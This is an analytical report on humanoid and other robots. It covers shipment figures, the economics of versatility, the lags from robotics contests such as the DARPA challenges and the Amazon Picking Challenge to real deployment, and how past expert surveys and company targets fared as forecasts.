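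| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | More than 70% to "industrial and commercial" uses |

IDC and Counterpoint agree that most humanoids were not doing ordinary jobs. Estimates from Smart Analytics Global, which appear in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026), seem to contradict them, possibly because of what it counts as "commercial". Counterpoint's service, manufacturing and warehouse categories add up to only 37%, so reaching Smart Analytics Global's 70% would mean adding many of the robots that perform on stage or collect data. Renting out robots for performances is a commercial use, but it is little evidence of factory work.

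Counterpoint's figures imply that about 2,900 humanoids went to manufacturing in six months. Factories install roughly 300,000 conventional industrial robots every six months, so humanoids made up about 1% of new factory robots. Some of the 2,900 were probably still in trials.

The number of robots doing real-world work is growing fast from this small base. Sellers reports that IDC's figure for the share of shipments going to such work rose from about 16% in 2025 to 30% in the first half of 2026. Shipments also rose, so the number of robots going to real-world work increased from about 3,000 in all of 2025 to 7,500 in six months. But real-world work includes shops and tourism as well as factories, and DIGITIMES reports that most of the growth in the third quarter came from shops, theme parks and public places.

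Prices also suggest that factory machines are a minority. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the average humanoid sold for just under $30,000, down from about $37,000 a year earlier. Agility plans to sell the next Digit for about $200,000. Counterpoint finds strong demand for small humanoids in entertainment and research, and these lower the average price.

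Some robots in data-collection centres are learning factory skills. A training centre that opened in Cixi, in eastern China, in May 2026 has 40 robots and expects to provide more than 90 hours of effective training a day. That is just over two hours per robot, which suggests that much of the day is spent on setup, repairs or waiting. These robots may help later models do factory work, but they aren't producing anything for sale yet.

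Shipments also depend on government policy. Chinese ministries have launched a programme to build the capacity to deploy humanoids at a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026, according to Xinhua. In the United States, a rule from July 2026 blocks new authorisations for foreign-made mobile robots, though already approved models can stay on sale. IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) forecasts that American humanoid makers will reach mass production only at the end of 2028. American factories may therefore have fewer humanoids than Chinese ones even if the robots are equally capable, and Chinese factories may adopt some humanoids before they are worth the price.

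### Does a factory robot need a human shape?

Ben Armstrong argues that humanoids are an expensive solution to a problem that can be solved cheaply. Part of the objection is that car factories are already so heavily automated that humanoids may have limited room to raise productivity. Sterling Anderson of General Motors doubts that robots need legs, and the company is testing robots that have arms and hands but don't walk. Renault has introduced a robot without a head.

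Humanoid makers reply that factories are designed for people. Shelves, tools and aisles suit someone of ordinary height with two hands, so a robot of the same shape could take over many jobs without changes to the production line. Zhang Hanwen, Aitu's chief executive, expects humanoids to complement conventional robot arms by doing varied work in less orderly surroundings.

Zhang's own robot supports only part of this argument. It moves on wheels, because Aitu considered them more practical than feet, and it needs a different hand for each type of operation. Zhang says the robot's software, vision and hands are essential, while its human form is exterior design, meant partly to make human colleagues comfortable. The model Galbot launched for heavy factory work also has wheels and two arms.

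The two sides therefore agree about hands more than they admit. Legs would help on stairs, over obstacles or in places too tight for a wheeled base, but most factory floors are flat. The BMW robots averaged 13 steps per part, and a wheeled robot could probably have covered that distance unless the racks left no room for it.

Versatility is the better argument for an expensive robot, and its value depends on how many jobs each robot does. Suppose a general-purpose robot costs *H* over five years, plus *c* to set up each job, while a simpler machine costs *S* per job. For one robot to be cheaper than a set of simpler machines, the number of jobs *k* must satisfy

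*k* > *H* / (*S* − *c*).

Based on Agility's prices, *H* is about $380,000 and *c* is $20,000, assuming every new job costs as much to set up as the first. If a simpler machine costs $60,000, the humanoid needs to do ten jobs to be cheaper. If the simpler machine costs $200,000, the humanoid needs to do only three.

The robot also has to do those jobs at different times. Ten stations that run all day need ten humanoids, so versatility saves nothing there. Versatility is most useful in factories that make small batches or have many tasks that each take an hour a day. Armstrong's objection is therefore strong for a station that does one thing all year but much weaker for a workshop that changes products every week.

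The trials so far hardly test this, because most give each robot one job in one controlled area. A better test would put a humanoid, a wheeled robot with two arms and a simpler machine on the same set of jobs for several months. The factory would record how many good parts each produced, how often people had to intervene, how long it took to change jobs and the full cost of installation. If the humanoid could switch between, say, five jobs in a day without an engineer, its makers would have a strong case, though the case for legs would be much weaker if the wheeled robot did equally well.

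Repeat orders would also be useful evidence, because a factory that has used a robot for a year knows costs that outsiders can't see. According to Sellers, Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to take humanoids into production in manufacturing or supply chains by 2028, and thinks purpose-built wheeled robots will do better in busy warehouses for now. After its Spartanburg trial, BMW is continuing with Figure's new model and has begun testing a humanoid from Hexagon Robotics in Leipzig. That is evidence of continued interest, but BMW is still comparing robots and describes them as a supplement to its existing automation.

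## Earlier contests and how long the work took to follow

The factory trials of humanoids are too recent to show the deployment lag, which is the time between a contest or laboratory result and production deployment of the matching work. Three older contests, in driving, warehouse picking and disaster response, are a better guide.

### From a desert race to driverless taxis

In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself along a 240 km route in the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best covered 11.78 km. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a new course of 212 km. Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours and 54 minutes, an average of 31 km/h. The longest distance driven grew 18-fold in 19 months, an even faster improvement than in the humanoid half marathon.

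The 2005 course had narrow tunnels and more than 100 sharp turns but no traffic. Teams received the route as a list of GPS points two hours before the start. DARPA added traffic in the Urban Challenge of November 2007. Vehicles had six hours to drive about 96 km on the streets of a closed air force base in California, obeying traffic rules among other robots and human drivers. The course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Six of the 11 finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon University's team won the $2 million prize.

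In 2009 Google started a self-driving car project under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and recruited engineers from Carnegie Mellon's. The project later became Waymo. Waymo (2020) dates the first driverless ride on public roads to October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is blind, took one. The company opened a taxi service in Phoenix in late 2018 with a safety driver in every car, according to New Atlas. Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) reports that it began carrying a few hundred selected riders without safety drivers in summer 2019. The public could book driverless rides from 8 October 2020, 15 years after Stanley's win.

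The service stayed small for several more years. In May 2024 it was giving 50,000 rides a week (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* puts the number at 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026, so it grew fivefold in 11 months and then doubled in the next 11. Waymo was aiming for a million a week during 2026 (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026). In November it still reported more than half a million (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026), so it will probably miss that target.

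Passengers in California could first take freeway trips in Waymo's driverless cars in November 2025, 18 years after the Urban Challenge. According to Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026), Waymo paused these trips in May 2026 because several cars had driven into construction zones, and began to restore them in late July. On 5 November 2026 three cars entered another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November.

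Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, out of the 13 where it operates (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The California ban will last until the company satisfies the regulator that it has fixed the problem (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Meanwhile, Waymo is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, much as its taxi service operated in 2018.

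### Picking items from a shelf

Amazon held its first Picking Challenge in Seattle in May 2015, with 26 teams. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes the rules. An autonomous robot had 20 minutes to take 12 specified items from one of Amazon's shelving pods and put them in a container. The teams knew the full set of 25 products in advance. A correct pick earned 10 to 20 points, depending on how many other items shared the bin. Teams lost 12 points for removing a wrong item, 5 for damaging an item and 3 for dropping the target.

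The winning team, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten correct items and one wrong one, for 148 of a possible 190 points. About half the teams scored nothing, and all the teams together picked only 36 correct items. A warehouse worker takes 5 to 10 seconds per item and would have needed one to two minutes to pick all 12.

Some of the failures had little to do with grasping. One robot wound its vacuum hose around its arm because it had to reach a bottle in a position the team had not tested. Another team taped an umbrella to its robot to block the convention hall's lights.

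The contest also left out much of what makes the job hard. Items stood side by side in loosely packed bins, and teams could measure the shelf's exact position beforehand. Amazon used only the 12 central bins because many robot arms could not reach the others.

In 2016 the bins were more cluttered than in 2015. The winner picked nine of 12 items, one fewer than the previous year's winner, but the average score of the top ten teams rose by 38%, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016). A forecaster who tracked only the winner's item count would have seen a slight decline while the field was improving. In 2017, the contest's last year, Amazon included products that teams saw only shortly before their run.

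Correll and colleagues thought that this kind of warehouse work could "believably be automated using existing or near-future technologies", but expected it to need substantial scientific progress. They warned that robots would have to push objects aside in tightly packed bins and would need better sensing at the point of contact. Amazon's Vulcan robots eventually did this with force sensors. Vulcan Pick, which does almost the same job as the contest robots, began its warehouse trial in October 2024, more than nine years after the first contest.

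Picking from open bins is easier, and robots began doing it commercially much sooner. By early 2020 the American company Covariant had a robot picking items at an electrical wholesaler's warehouse near Berlin.

### Robots for disasters

DARPA held the finals of its Robotics Challenge in California in June 2015. *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, the official account by Krotkov, Hackett and colleagues (2017), describes the eight tasks. Each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Remote operators helped over a deliberately poor connection. A South Korean team won the $2 million prize by completing all eight tasks in under 45 minutes.

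The German team NimbRo completed seven of the eight tasks in 34 minutes but did not attempt the stairs, because it had lacked the time to develop that skill for the finals. Soon afterwards, its robot climbed stairs in the laboratory in 149 seconds, according to *NimbRo Rescue* (2018). Adding that time to the contest run gives about 36 and a half minutes for all eight tasks, which would have won. The team's second run ended badly when debris caught in the robot.

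In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own accounts of their errors. All of the top six teams had made serious operator errors, and the researchers found no evidence that any robot fell because it moved too fast. Small differences from practice also caused trouble, such as a drill bit slightly longer than the one a team had trained with. The researchers' own robot, an Atlas from Boston Dynamics, typically ran for hours or at most days before something broke.

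The finals also let people walk in and rescue a robot, which might not be possible at a disaster site. Atkeson and colleagues judged that, of the teams that attempted every task, only two would have been useful, or perhaps even survived, without such rescues. One of the two was their own team, so they may be biased, but they also wrote that no robot in the contest could have coped with a site like the Fukushima nuclear plant.

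Before the finals, DARPA predicted that the resulting technologies would "transform the field of robotics". A month after them, Popular Science called for another contest in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*. Later trials explain some of the disappointment. In 2019 researchers tested NASA's Valkyrie, a humanoid that had also taken part in the Robotics Challenge programme, on bomb-response tasks. It succeeded in 19 of 33 timed runs and fell in ten, according to *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019). *Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing* (2023) reports that at a later contest for remotely operated robots, the only humanoids that didn't fall were those with wheels instead of legs.

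The laboratory that came second in 2015 has since made its robots much faster and more autonomous. Calvert (2026) reports in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* that one of the laboratory's humanoids opened and walked through a door in 14 seconds. In repeated tests, its newest robot approached and opened a push door 11 times in a row and a pull door 12 times in a row. The results are good, but a robot that failed one time in five would still succeed 12 times in a row about 7% of the time.

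No robot from the finals appears to have entered routine disaster or industrial work. The people and methods had more influence on later work than the robots themselves. Jerry Pratt, who helped lead the second-placed team, later became chief technology officer of Figure, whose humanoids loaded sheet metal at BMW in 2025.

### How long were the lags?

The table counts driving as deployed when the public could book a ride with nobody at the wheel. It dates picking to February 2026, when Rivière and Denain rated the work as in production deployment, though the robots may have reached that stage earlier. Disaster response will count as deployed when robots are used routinely outside trials, which has not happened.

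| Contest | Start | First pilot of matching work | Lag to production deployment | Lag under other choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Challenge | November 2007 | Summer 2019 | 12.9 years | 15 years from the 2005 desert race; 18.3 years to 500,000 rides a week |
| Amazon Picking Challenge | May 2015 | October 2024 | At most 10.8 years | Under 5 years to commercial picking from open bins; about 12 years to Vulcan's planned expansion in 2027 |
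| DARPA Robotics Challenge | June 2015 | None known | More than 11.5 years so far | About 10 years to Figure's work at BMW, if a pilot in a different job counts |

The picking lag ranges from under five years to about 12, depending on the end point chosen. Most of that difference comes from how closely the work has to match the contest, so a forecaster has to specify the exact job before using a lag to predict when robots will do it.

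The disaster robots are also a reason not to average only the completed cases. That average is just under 12 years, but it leaves out the disaster robots, whose wait is already almost that long and may never end. The median avoids this problem. Picking had the shortest lag, so the median is the shorter of driving's 12.9 years and the eventual lag for disaster response. Disaster response has already taken 11.5 years, so the median must be between 11.5 and 12.9 years.

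### What filled the time

Much of the work went into situations that the contests had left out. A problem that occurs once in a million rides comes up about every two weeks at half a million rides a week, and about every 20 weeks at 50,000. A pilot with a few hundred riders might never encounter it, so new problems keep appearing as a service grows. Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver before the freeway incidents of November 2026.

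Showing that a car is safe also takes a lot of driving. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. By the 3/*n* rule, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. Less serious crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. But Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that the company keeps changing its software and vehicles, so older miles may be weak evidence of how safe the current cars are.

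Cost matters at every stage. In February 2026 Waymo (2026) announced that it had raised $16 billion, 8,000 times the prize for winning the Urban Challenge. It gave 15 million rides in 2025. A warehouse robot needs far less money, but it has to compete with a person who picks 360 to 720 items an hour. Disasters are rare and few organisations would buy a robot for them, so companies probably had little reason to spend ten years making the contest robots reliable.

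Regulators can delay a driverless taxi or, as on California's freeways, send it back to testing. Cities place similar limits on delivery robots. A robot arm inside a warehouse needs no comparable permission, yet Amazon still took more than nine years to start a trial of the job set in the contest. Making a robot reliable, fast and affordable can therefore take about a decade even when it needs no outside approval.

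### Are these contests a fair sample?

Three contests would be too few to predict reliably how long the work will take to follow the next one, even if they were a random sample. If the next contest comes from the same population, its lag has a one-in-four chance of being longer than all three earlier lags and the same chance of being shorter than all three, so it would fall within their range only half the time.

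These contests are also a biased sample. People remember the desert races partly because driverless taxis followed, and contests that led nowhere are easier to forget, so the remembered lags between contest and practical work are too short. Atkeson and colleagues point out that DARPA held three contests for driving and only one for disaster response, so part of the difference between the two fields may come from how long the organisers kept paying for progress.

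These examples are also biased toward long lags, because DARPA deliberately chose very hard problems, while easier work often reached customers without a famous contest. Starship began delivering on American campuses in 2018, four years after the company's founding. Dyna's napkin-folding robots went from a laboratory result to commercial laundry work in less than a year. A lag of 12 years is therefore a reasonable starting point for a difficult job in an uncontrolled setting, but probably far too long for folding towels at a fixed table.

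### Reasons to expect shorter lags now

Developers no longer have to start from scratch on each robot task. In 2015 many picking teams wrote software specifically to recognise 25 known products. Pretrained models can now recognise a much wider range of objects, and some can attempt a simple handling task after one demonstration. A company can also reuse the same model in many jobs, so work on one job may make the next quicker to automate.

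Hardware is cheaper and more plentiful too. DARPA paid for six Atlas robots for the teams that had done best in a simulated contest. Makers now ship tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and the small ones are cheap. Atkeson and colleagues skipped most of the tasks in a rehearsal because they feared that a fall would wreck their Atlas, but a laboratory with several cheap robots can let them fall during testing.

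Companies also have far more capital than the mostly university-based teams that entered these contests. A company with enough money can build hundreds of robots, test them in parallel and pay people to deal with their failures while the software improves.

The newest argument is that AI will speed up robotics research. In 2026 AI solved famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and it may do something similar for robotics. Simulating contact accurately, for example, is largely a problem of physics and programming. Calvert used several AI tools extensively to develop the door-opening software. An expert could use it to program a new door behaviour in under two hours of active work, though Calvert doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from AI.

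These changes make the historical lags an unreliable guide to the next decade. All the contests in the table took place before general-purpose AI models could write software or control a robot, and choosing end points carefully cannot correct for that.

### What faster research can't shorten

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a proof without waiting for real-world results. Someone who designs a better gripper has to build it, test it on real objects and find out whether it still works after six months. Faster research would help with the design but wouldn't shorten the six-month test.

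Waymo's history gives a rough idea of how much this matters. About 7.9 years passed between the Urban Challenge and the first driverless ride on public roads, and another 5.0 years before the service opened to the public. If the first period was mostly research and the second mostly trials, and AI had made research *s* times as fast, the lag would have been

7.9/*s* + 5.0 years.

If the research were ten times as fast, the lag would be 5.8 years, and no further speedup in research could bring it below five. In practice, research and trials were not so cleanly separated, because the research needed physical tests and the trials led to more research. The table shows how the lag changes if AI speeds up different parts of the work tenfold.

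| What becomes ten times as fast | Lag |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.9 years |
| Half of the work before the first driverless ride | 9.3 years |
| All of the work before the first driverless ride | 5.8 years |
| All of the work before it and half of the work after it | 3.5 years |

Money can also shorten trials, up to a point, by paying for more cars. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, 1,000 cars need five years to cover 250 million miles, while 10,000 cars need six months. But a regulator has good reason not to allow 10,000 driverless cars on the road until a smaller fleet has proved safe, so some trials have to happen one after another, however much money a company has.

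Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) expects AI to automate physical work later than cognitive work, partly because companies can copy software at once but need years to produce millions of robots. The number of robots in the world took six years to double most recently. Forethought estimates that with abundant AI labour and today's physical technology, robots could build enough factories and robots to double their number in about a year. Forethought calls the analysis rough, and the estimate assumes that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies. Even so, it implies that production could grow several times faster than in the past and still take years to reach a large scale.

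Robots need the most calendar time to prove themselves where a mistake can hurt someone. A driverless van or a humanoid that walks among workers needs a long safety record. A fenced warehouse arm that makes 200 attempts an hour can complete 3,000 trials in 15 hours, enough to establish a 99.9% success rate if none fails. Its owner would still need months to learn how it wears, but can use it in the meantime. If AI speeds up robotics research, warehouse picking and fixed factory stations should benefit first, and past lags between contest and working robot will overstate their wait the most.

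## Past forecasts and how they turned out

In May and June 2016, machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would manage each of 32 tasks, including winning a road race, folding laundry and building LEGO sets. Some of their dates have now passed, so we can check whether they could tell which physical skills would come first.

### The 2016 survey, ten years on

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had papers at two leading conferences, and 352 responded. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to try. Respondents gave three estimates for each task, each pairing a probability with a date. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's estimates, averaged the curves and took the date at which the average reached 50% as the forecast. They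 forecast dates for whole occupations in a similar way.

| Task or job | The test | People asked | Wait for a 50% chance | Date | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | A two-legged robot beats the fastest people over 5 km of city streets | 28 | 11.8 years | Spring 2028 | Feasible |
| Folding laundry | As well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee | 30 | 5.6 years | Early 2022 | Not shown |
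| LEGO | Assemble any set from its instructions with general-purpose robot hardware | 35 | 8.4 years | Autumn 2024 | Not shown |
| Truck driving | Machines can do the job better and more cheaply than people | – | About 11 years | 2027 | A few routes |
| Retail sales | As for truck driving | – | About 15 years | 2031 | No |

No robot appears to have raced elite runners over exactly 5 km, but one would almost certainly win. The robot that won the 2026 half-marathon ran more than four times that distance at an average pace of about 11:57 per 5 km. The Ethiopian runner Berihu Aregawi set a 5 km road record of 12:49 in 2021. Under the survey's definition, a task is feasible once a laboratory could do it within a year. Honor's team reached this pace in April 2026, two years before the experts' date, so the race was feasible by April 2025 at the latest, about three years early.

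Published results don't show a robot passing the laundry test. The folding robots from Physical Intelligence and Dyna were both slower than people. The task may still be feasible, since Figure's robots nearly reached human speed at parcel sorting and a well-funded laboratory might do the same with shop clothes within a year. Even if laundry is already feasible in this sense, it became so nearly five years later than forecast.

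The LEGO test is hard because it covers any set, including those with thousands of pieces. A robot that placed 99.9% of pieces correctly but couldn't fix its mistakes would finish a 1,000-piece set only 37% of the time. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain still classed furniture assembly, a similar job, as early research.

The forecast dates for truck driving and retail sales are still in the future. The American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in 2025, but a few suitable routes make up only a small part of truck drivers' work. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected retail sales to be automatable within 10 years, a date that has already passed, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 20 years.

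### The wrong order

The median dates put the race six years after laundry, but the race came first. This is a problem for anyone using progress on one task to date another. According to the 2016 figures, the race should take 2.1 times as long as laundry to become feasible. A forecaster who trusted that ratio and saw a robot win after 9.9 years would have wrongly concluded that laundry had been feasible since early 2021.

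The respondents may have based their forecasts for running on the robots they had seen. A year before the survey, humanoids at the DARPA finals struggled with doors and rubble, and several fell. The respondents could hardly have known that training in simulation would later work much better for legs than for hands.

Grace and colleagues asked each respondent to estimate dates for only three or four of the 32 tasks, assigned at random. Few people can have given dates for both the race and laundry, so the order of the two tasks comes from comparing the answers of two largely separate groups. Respondents who had to compare the tasks directly might have thought harder about what makes each one difficult.

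Across all kinds of tasks, the experts did have some idea of the order. Levermore (2023) checked their forecasts in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, using Brier scores. A Brier score is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21 on what had become feasible by February 2023. They would have scored 0.26 if all their waits had been 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had been shorter by the same factor. Shuffling the dates among the tasks at random gave 0.31, though Levermore tried only one shuffle.

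A score of 0.21 is only slightly better than always answering 50%. Most of the tasks involved language, games or other work on a computer. Levermore found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the experts predicted, and robotics more slowly. By 2026 even "robotics" was too broad a category, because robots could run sooner than predicted but took longer to do laundry.

### What thirty people can tell you

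The individual answers behind the 5.6-year figure varied widely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives details of the 2016 responses alongside a new survey from 2019. Of the 30 people asked about laundry in 2016, 14 were asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability. Their answers for a 50% chance ranged from one year to 100.

How the researchers asked the question also mattered. The median answer from those 14 people was a 90% chance that laundry would be feasible within ten years. The researchers asked the other 16 people for probabilities at fixed numbers of years, and their median for ten years was only 55%. Some of this gap could be due to chance because the groups were so small, but larger surveys have found similar effects.

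The median date also doesn't show how much doubt the experts expressed. Their combined forecast gave laundry a 50% chance of being feasible by early 2022 and a 75% chance by late 2030. Interpolating between those points gives about 64% for December 2026, which leaves roughly a one-in-three chance that laundry would still not be feasible. For LEGO, the same calculation leaves a 44% chance. If the two tasks were independent, there would be about a 16% chance that both were still unsolved, and a higher chance if the same difficulties delayed both. The experts' median dates were too early, but the outcome is well within the range they thought possible.

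Researchers also combine the answers in different ways. Grace's team averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Zhang's team preferred to describe each person's curve with two numbers, take the median of each number across the group, and draw a single curve from those medians, which is less sensitive to extreme answers. The choice of method barely affects some forecasts, but it moves the 2016 forecast for LEGO by more than ten years.

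| Task | How the answers were combined | 50% date in the 2016 survey | 50% date in the 2019 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | Average probabilities | 2022.1 | 2025.8 | 3.7 years later |
| Laundry | Median curve | 2024.1 | 2026.2 | 2.1 years later |
| LEGO | Average probabilities | 2024.8 | 2026.8 | 2.0 years later |
| LEGO | Median curve | 2035.3 | 2028.4 | 6.9 years earlier |

The same answers could therefore have supported a news report that experts had become more optimistic about LEGO, or one that they had become more pessimistic.

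### How the dates moved

The forecast date for laundry moved later between 2016 and 2019 with either method. Part of the change may come from the wording. In 2019 the researchers asked when a task would be "achieved and made public", which can happen well after it becomes feasible. They also made the LEGO test easier in one respect by allowing specialised hardware, and they didn't ask about the race.

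Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had taken part in 2016. The five who had given a date for the laundry task now put it about five years later, although only a little over three years had passed. Five people are far too few to represent the field, but this pattern is familiar in robotics.

The next surveys were much larger. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) received 2,778 responses in October 2023, and about 250 estimates for each task. That is roughly nine times as many estimates as the race received in 2016, which cuts the random error to about a third but doesn't correct mistakes that most researchers share.

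Respondents gave the race, laundry and LEGO tasks each at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, so the median dates were no later than 2033. The laundry forecast had certainly slipped, because the date from the 2016 survey had already passed. The median forecast for installing the electrical wiring in a new house, which was not in the 2016 survey, was 17 years away, in 2040.

The journal version of that paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the expected dates for 21 out of 32 tasks moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The average change was one year. LEGO and laundry were among the tasks whose dates fell most, though both are physical tasks that ChatGPT can't do. Respondents may have expected better language models to help robots, which turned out to be a good guess, or they may have become more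 optimistic about everything. Over the longer period since 2016, 15 of the 18 tasks in the comparison had moved later, as had truck driving and retail sales.

Respondents to the 2023 survey also appear to have misjudged the order of two tasks. They put house wiring ten years ahead of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, for which the median forecast was 27 years. AI solved several such problems in 2026. Some of those results may not meet the survey's requirement that the AI work without further human input, but progress in mathematics is clearly far ahead of the forecast. Robots have made much less progress on wiring, which involves reaching into walls, feeding flexible cable through holes and adapting to a building that doesn't match the plans.

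### Feasible, automatable and adopted

The surveys mostly concern feasibility, and the instructions for questions about human-level AI include the phrase "Think feasibility, not adoption". A task can be feasible long before it is common, as the gradual expansion of Amazon's Vulcan robots shows. So even if a survey's date for laundry is right, ordinary shops will still have to wait after that date for laundry robots.

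Respondents' forecasts for tasks and occupations may be inconsistent. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116. The dates should be close together because occupations are made up of tasks, but they are 69 years apart.

Grace and colleagues don't know why forecasts for occupations and tasks differ. They suggest that people may think of physical work when they consider occupations but not when they consider tasks, or may include the time needed for adoption despite instructions to ignore it. Either explanation would matter for robot forecasts. If people take "every task" to mean mainly computer work, a forecaster can't use the 2047 date for warehouse picking.

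In the larger survey, forecasts again depended on whether people were asked for dates or probabilities. People asked for the date by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task gave an average forecast of 17 years. Answers from people asked for probabilities over fixed periods implied 34 years. The researchers averaged the two because nobody knows which format is more accurate.

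### Company targets

Companies know more about their own plans than survey respondents do, but they also have reasons to sound confident. The table compares some targets that had deadlines with what happened.

| Target | When set | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: drone deliveries in perhaps four or five years | December 2013 | 2017–18 | First American customers in December 2022 |
| Tesla: several thousand Optimus humanoids doing useful work | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Still in research and development in January 2026 |
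| Serve: 2,000 delivery robots | Before 2025 | End of 2025 | Met in December 2025 |
| Coco: 10,000 delivery vehicles | June 2025 | 2026 | Just over a tenth built by November 2026 |
| Serve: tenfold revenue growth, to about $26 million | November 2025 | 2026 | $9–10 million by the company's August forecast |
| Waymo: a million rides a week | 2026 | End of 2026 | More than half a million in November 2026 |

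Jeff Bezos estimated on the American television programme *60 Minutes* how long Amazon would take to start delivering parcels by drone. It took nine years, about twice as long as he expected, and even then the deliveries reached only a few small areas. Amazon had working prototypes in 2013, so the delay was in turning a drone that could carry a parcel into a service that could do so safely over people's houses.

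Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in January 2025 that the company planned internally to build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year. He doubted that Tesla would reach that number but expected it to build several thousand. A year later he acknowledged that Optimus was not yet doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories. Those factories should have been an easy place to start, since Tesla controlled the buildings, the tasks and the decision to buy.

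Serve's results show why it matters what a company's targets measure. Serve built 2,000 robots on time, which depended mainly on money and suppliers, but missed its revenue target, which depended on customers placing enough orders.

For the five targets due in 2025 or 2026, the median company achieved a little over a third of what it had promised, counting Tesla's useful work as close to zero. This is a rough guide at best, because the list is short and people remember spectacular misses better than targets companies met. Still, forecasters should probably apply a smaller discount to targets for robots built than to targets for robots at work.

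### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks, who argues that robots need touch, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them each January since. Many give the earliest year in which Brooks thought something could happen. Three of them concern the kinds of work discussed here:

- Dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030. Brooks hoped they would arrive by 2040.
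- A robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle and puts it inside the front door would not appear in a laboratory before 2025 or in service before 2028.
- A driverless taxi service that lets passengers choose where to get in and out would not operate in a major American city before 2032, even within a limited area.

The prediction about hands looks right so far. Companies sell many jointed robot hands, and some performed impressively at the Beijing Games, but most paid handling still uses simple grippers and suction cups. The delivery prediction also stands, since companies are testing robots that climb to the porch but don't offer a routine service that takes parcels indoors.

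Brooks was much too pessimistic about taxis. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, eight years before the earliest date on the list. Remote staff still advise cars that run into trouble, so someone with a strict definition of "driverless" might not count the service. But passengers can travel between ordinary addresses with nobody at the wheel, which is what Brooks described.

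A sceptic's record can look better than it deserves when the predictions give only an earliest date. If useful robot hands arrive in 2060, "not before 2030" will be correct but will have been a poor guide to the date. A company that promises robots by 2025 has the opposite advantage, because its prediction is correct even if they arrive much earlier. Both kinds of forecast are easier to judge if they give a range, as Brooks did for hands.

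### Forecasts still open

Several of the survey forecasts can be scored within a few years. The ranges for the 2019 questions come from the two ways of combining the answers.

| What has to happen | Survey | Number of estimates | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot assembles an IKEA chair faster than a typical person, using the standard instructions | 2019 | 45 | Early 2027 to late 2028 |
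| A vehicle drives more safely and efficiently than a typical person in a wide range of conditions | 2019 | 41 | Late 2027 to late 2028 |
| A robot wires a new home with the same information a person would get | 2023 | About 250 | 2040 |

The IKEA forecast will be a good test because the task requires manipulation, speed and the ability to follow a plan. If a robot succeeds by the forecast date, handling will have improved very quickly from what Rivière and Denain described in early 2026. People could disagree about what counts as "a wide range of conditions" in the driving forecast, since Waymo's cars still have trouble with freeway construction zones.

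None of these questions measures how much work robots do. *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, comes closer. It compares future American employment in these jobs with the 2025 level. Thirty-five people have contributed forecasts, and the factors they discuss include the limited readiness of humanoid and four-legged robots, the option of renting robots to avoid a high purchase price, and union resistance.

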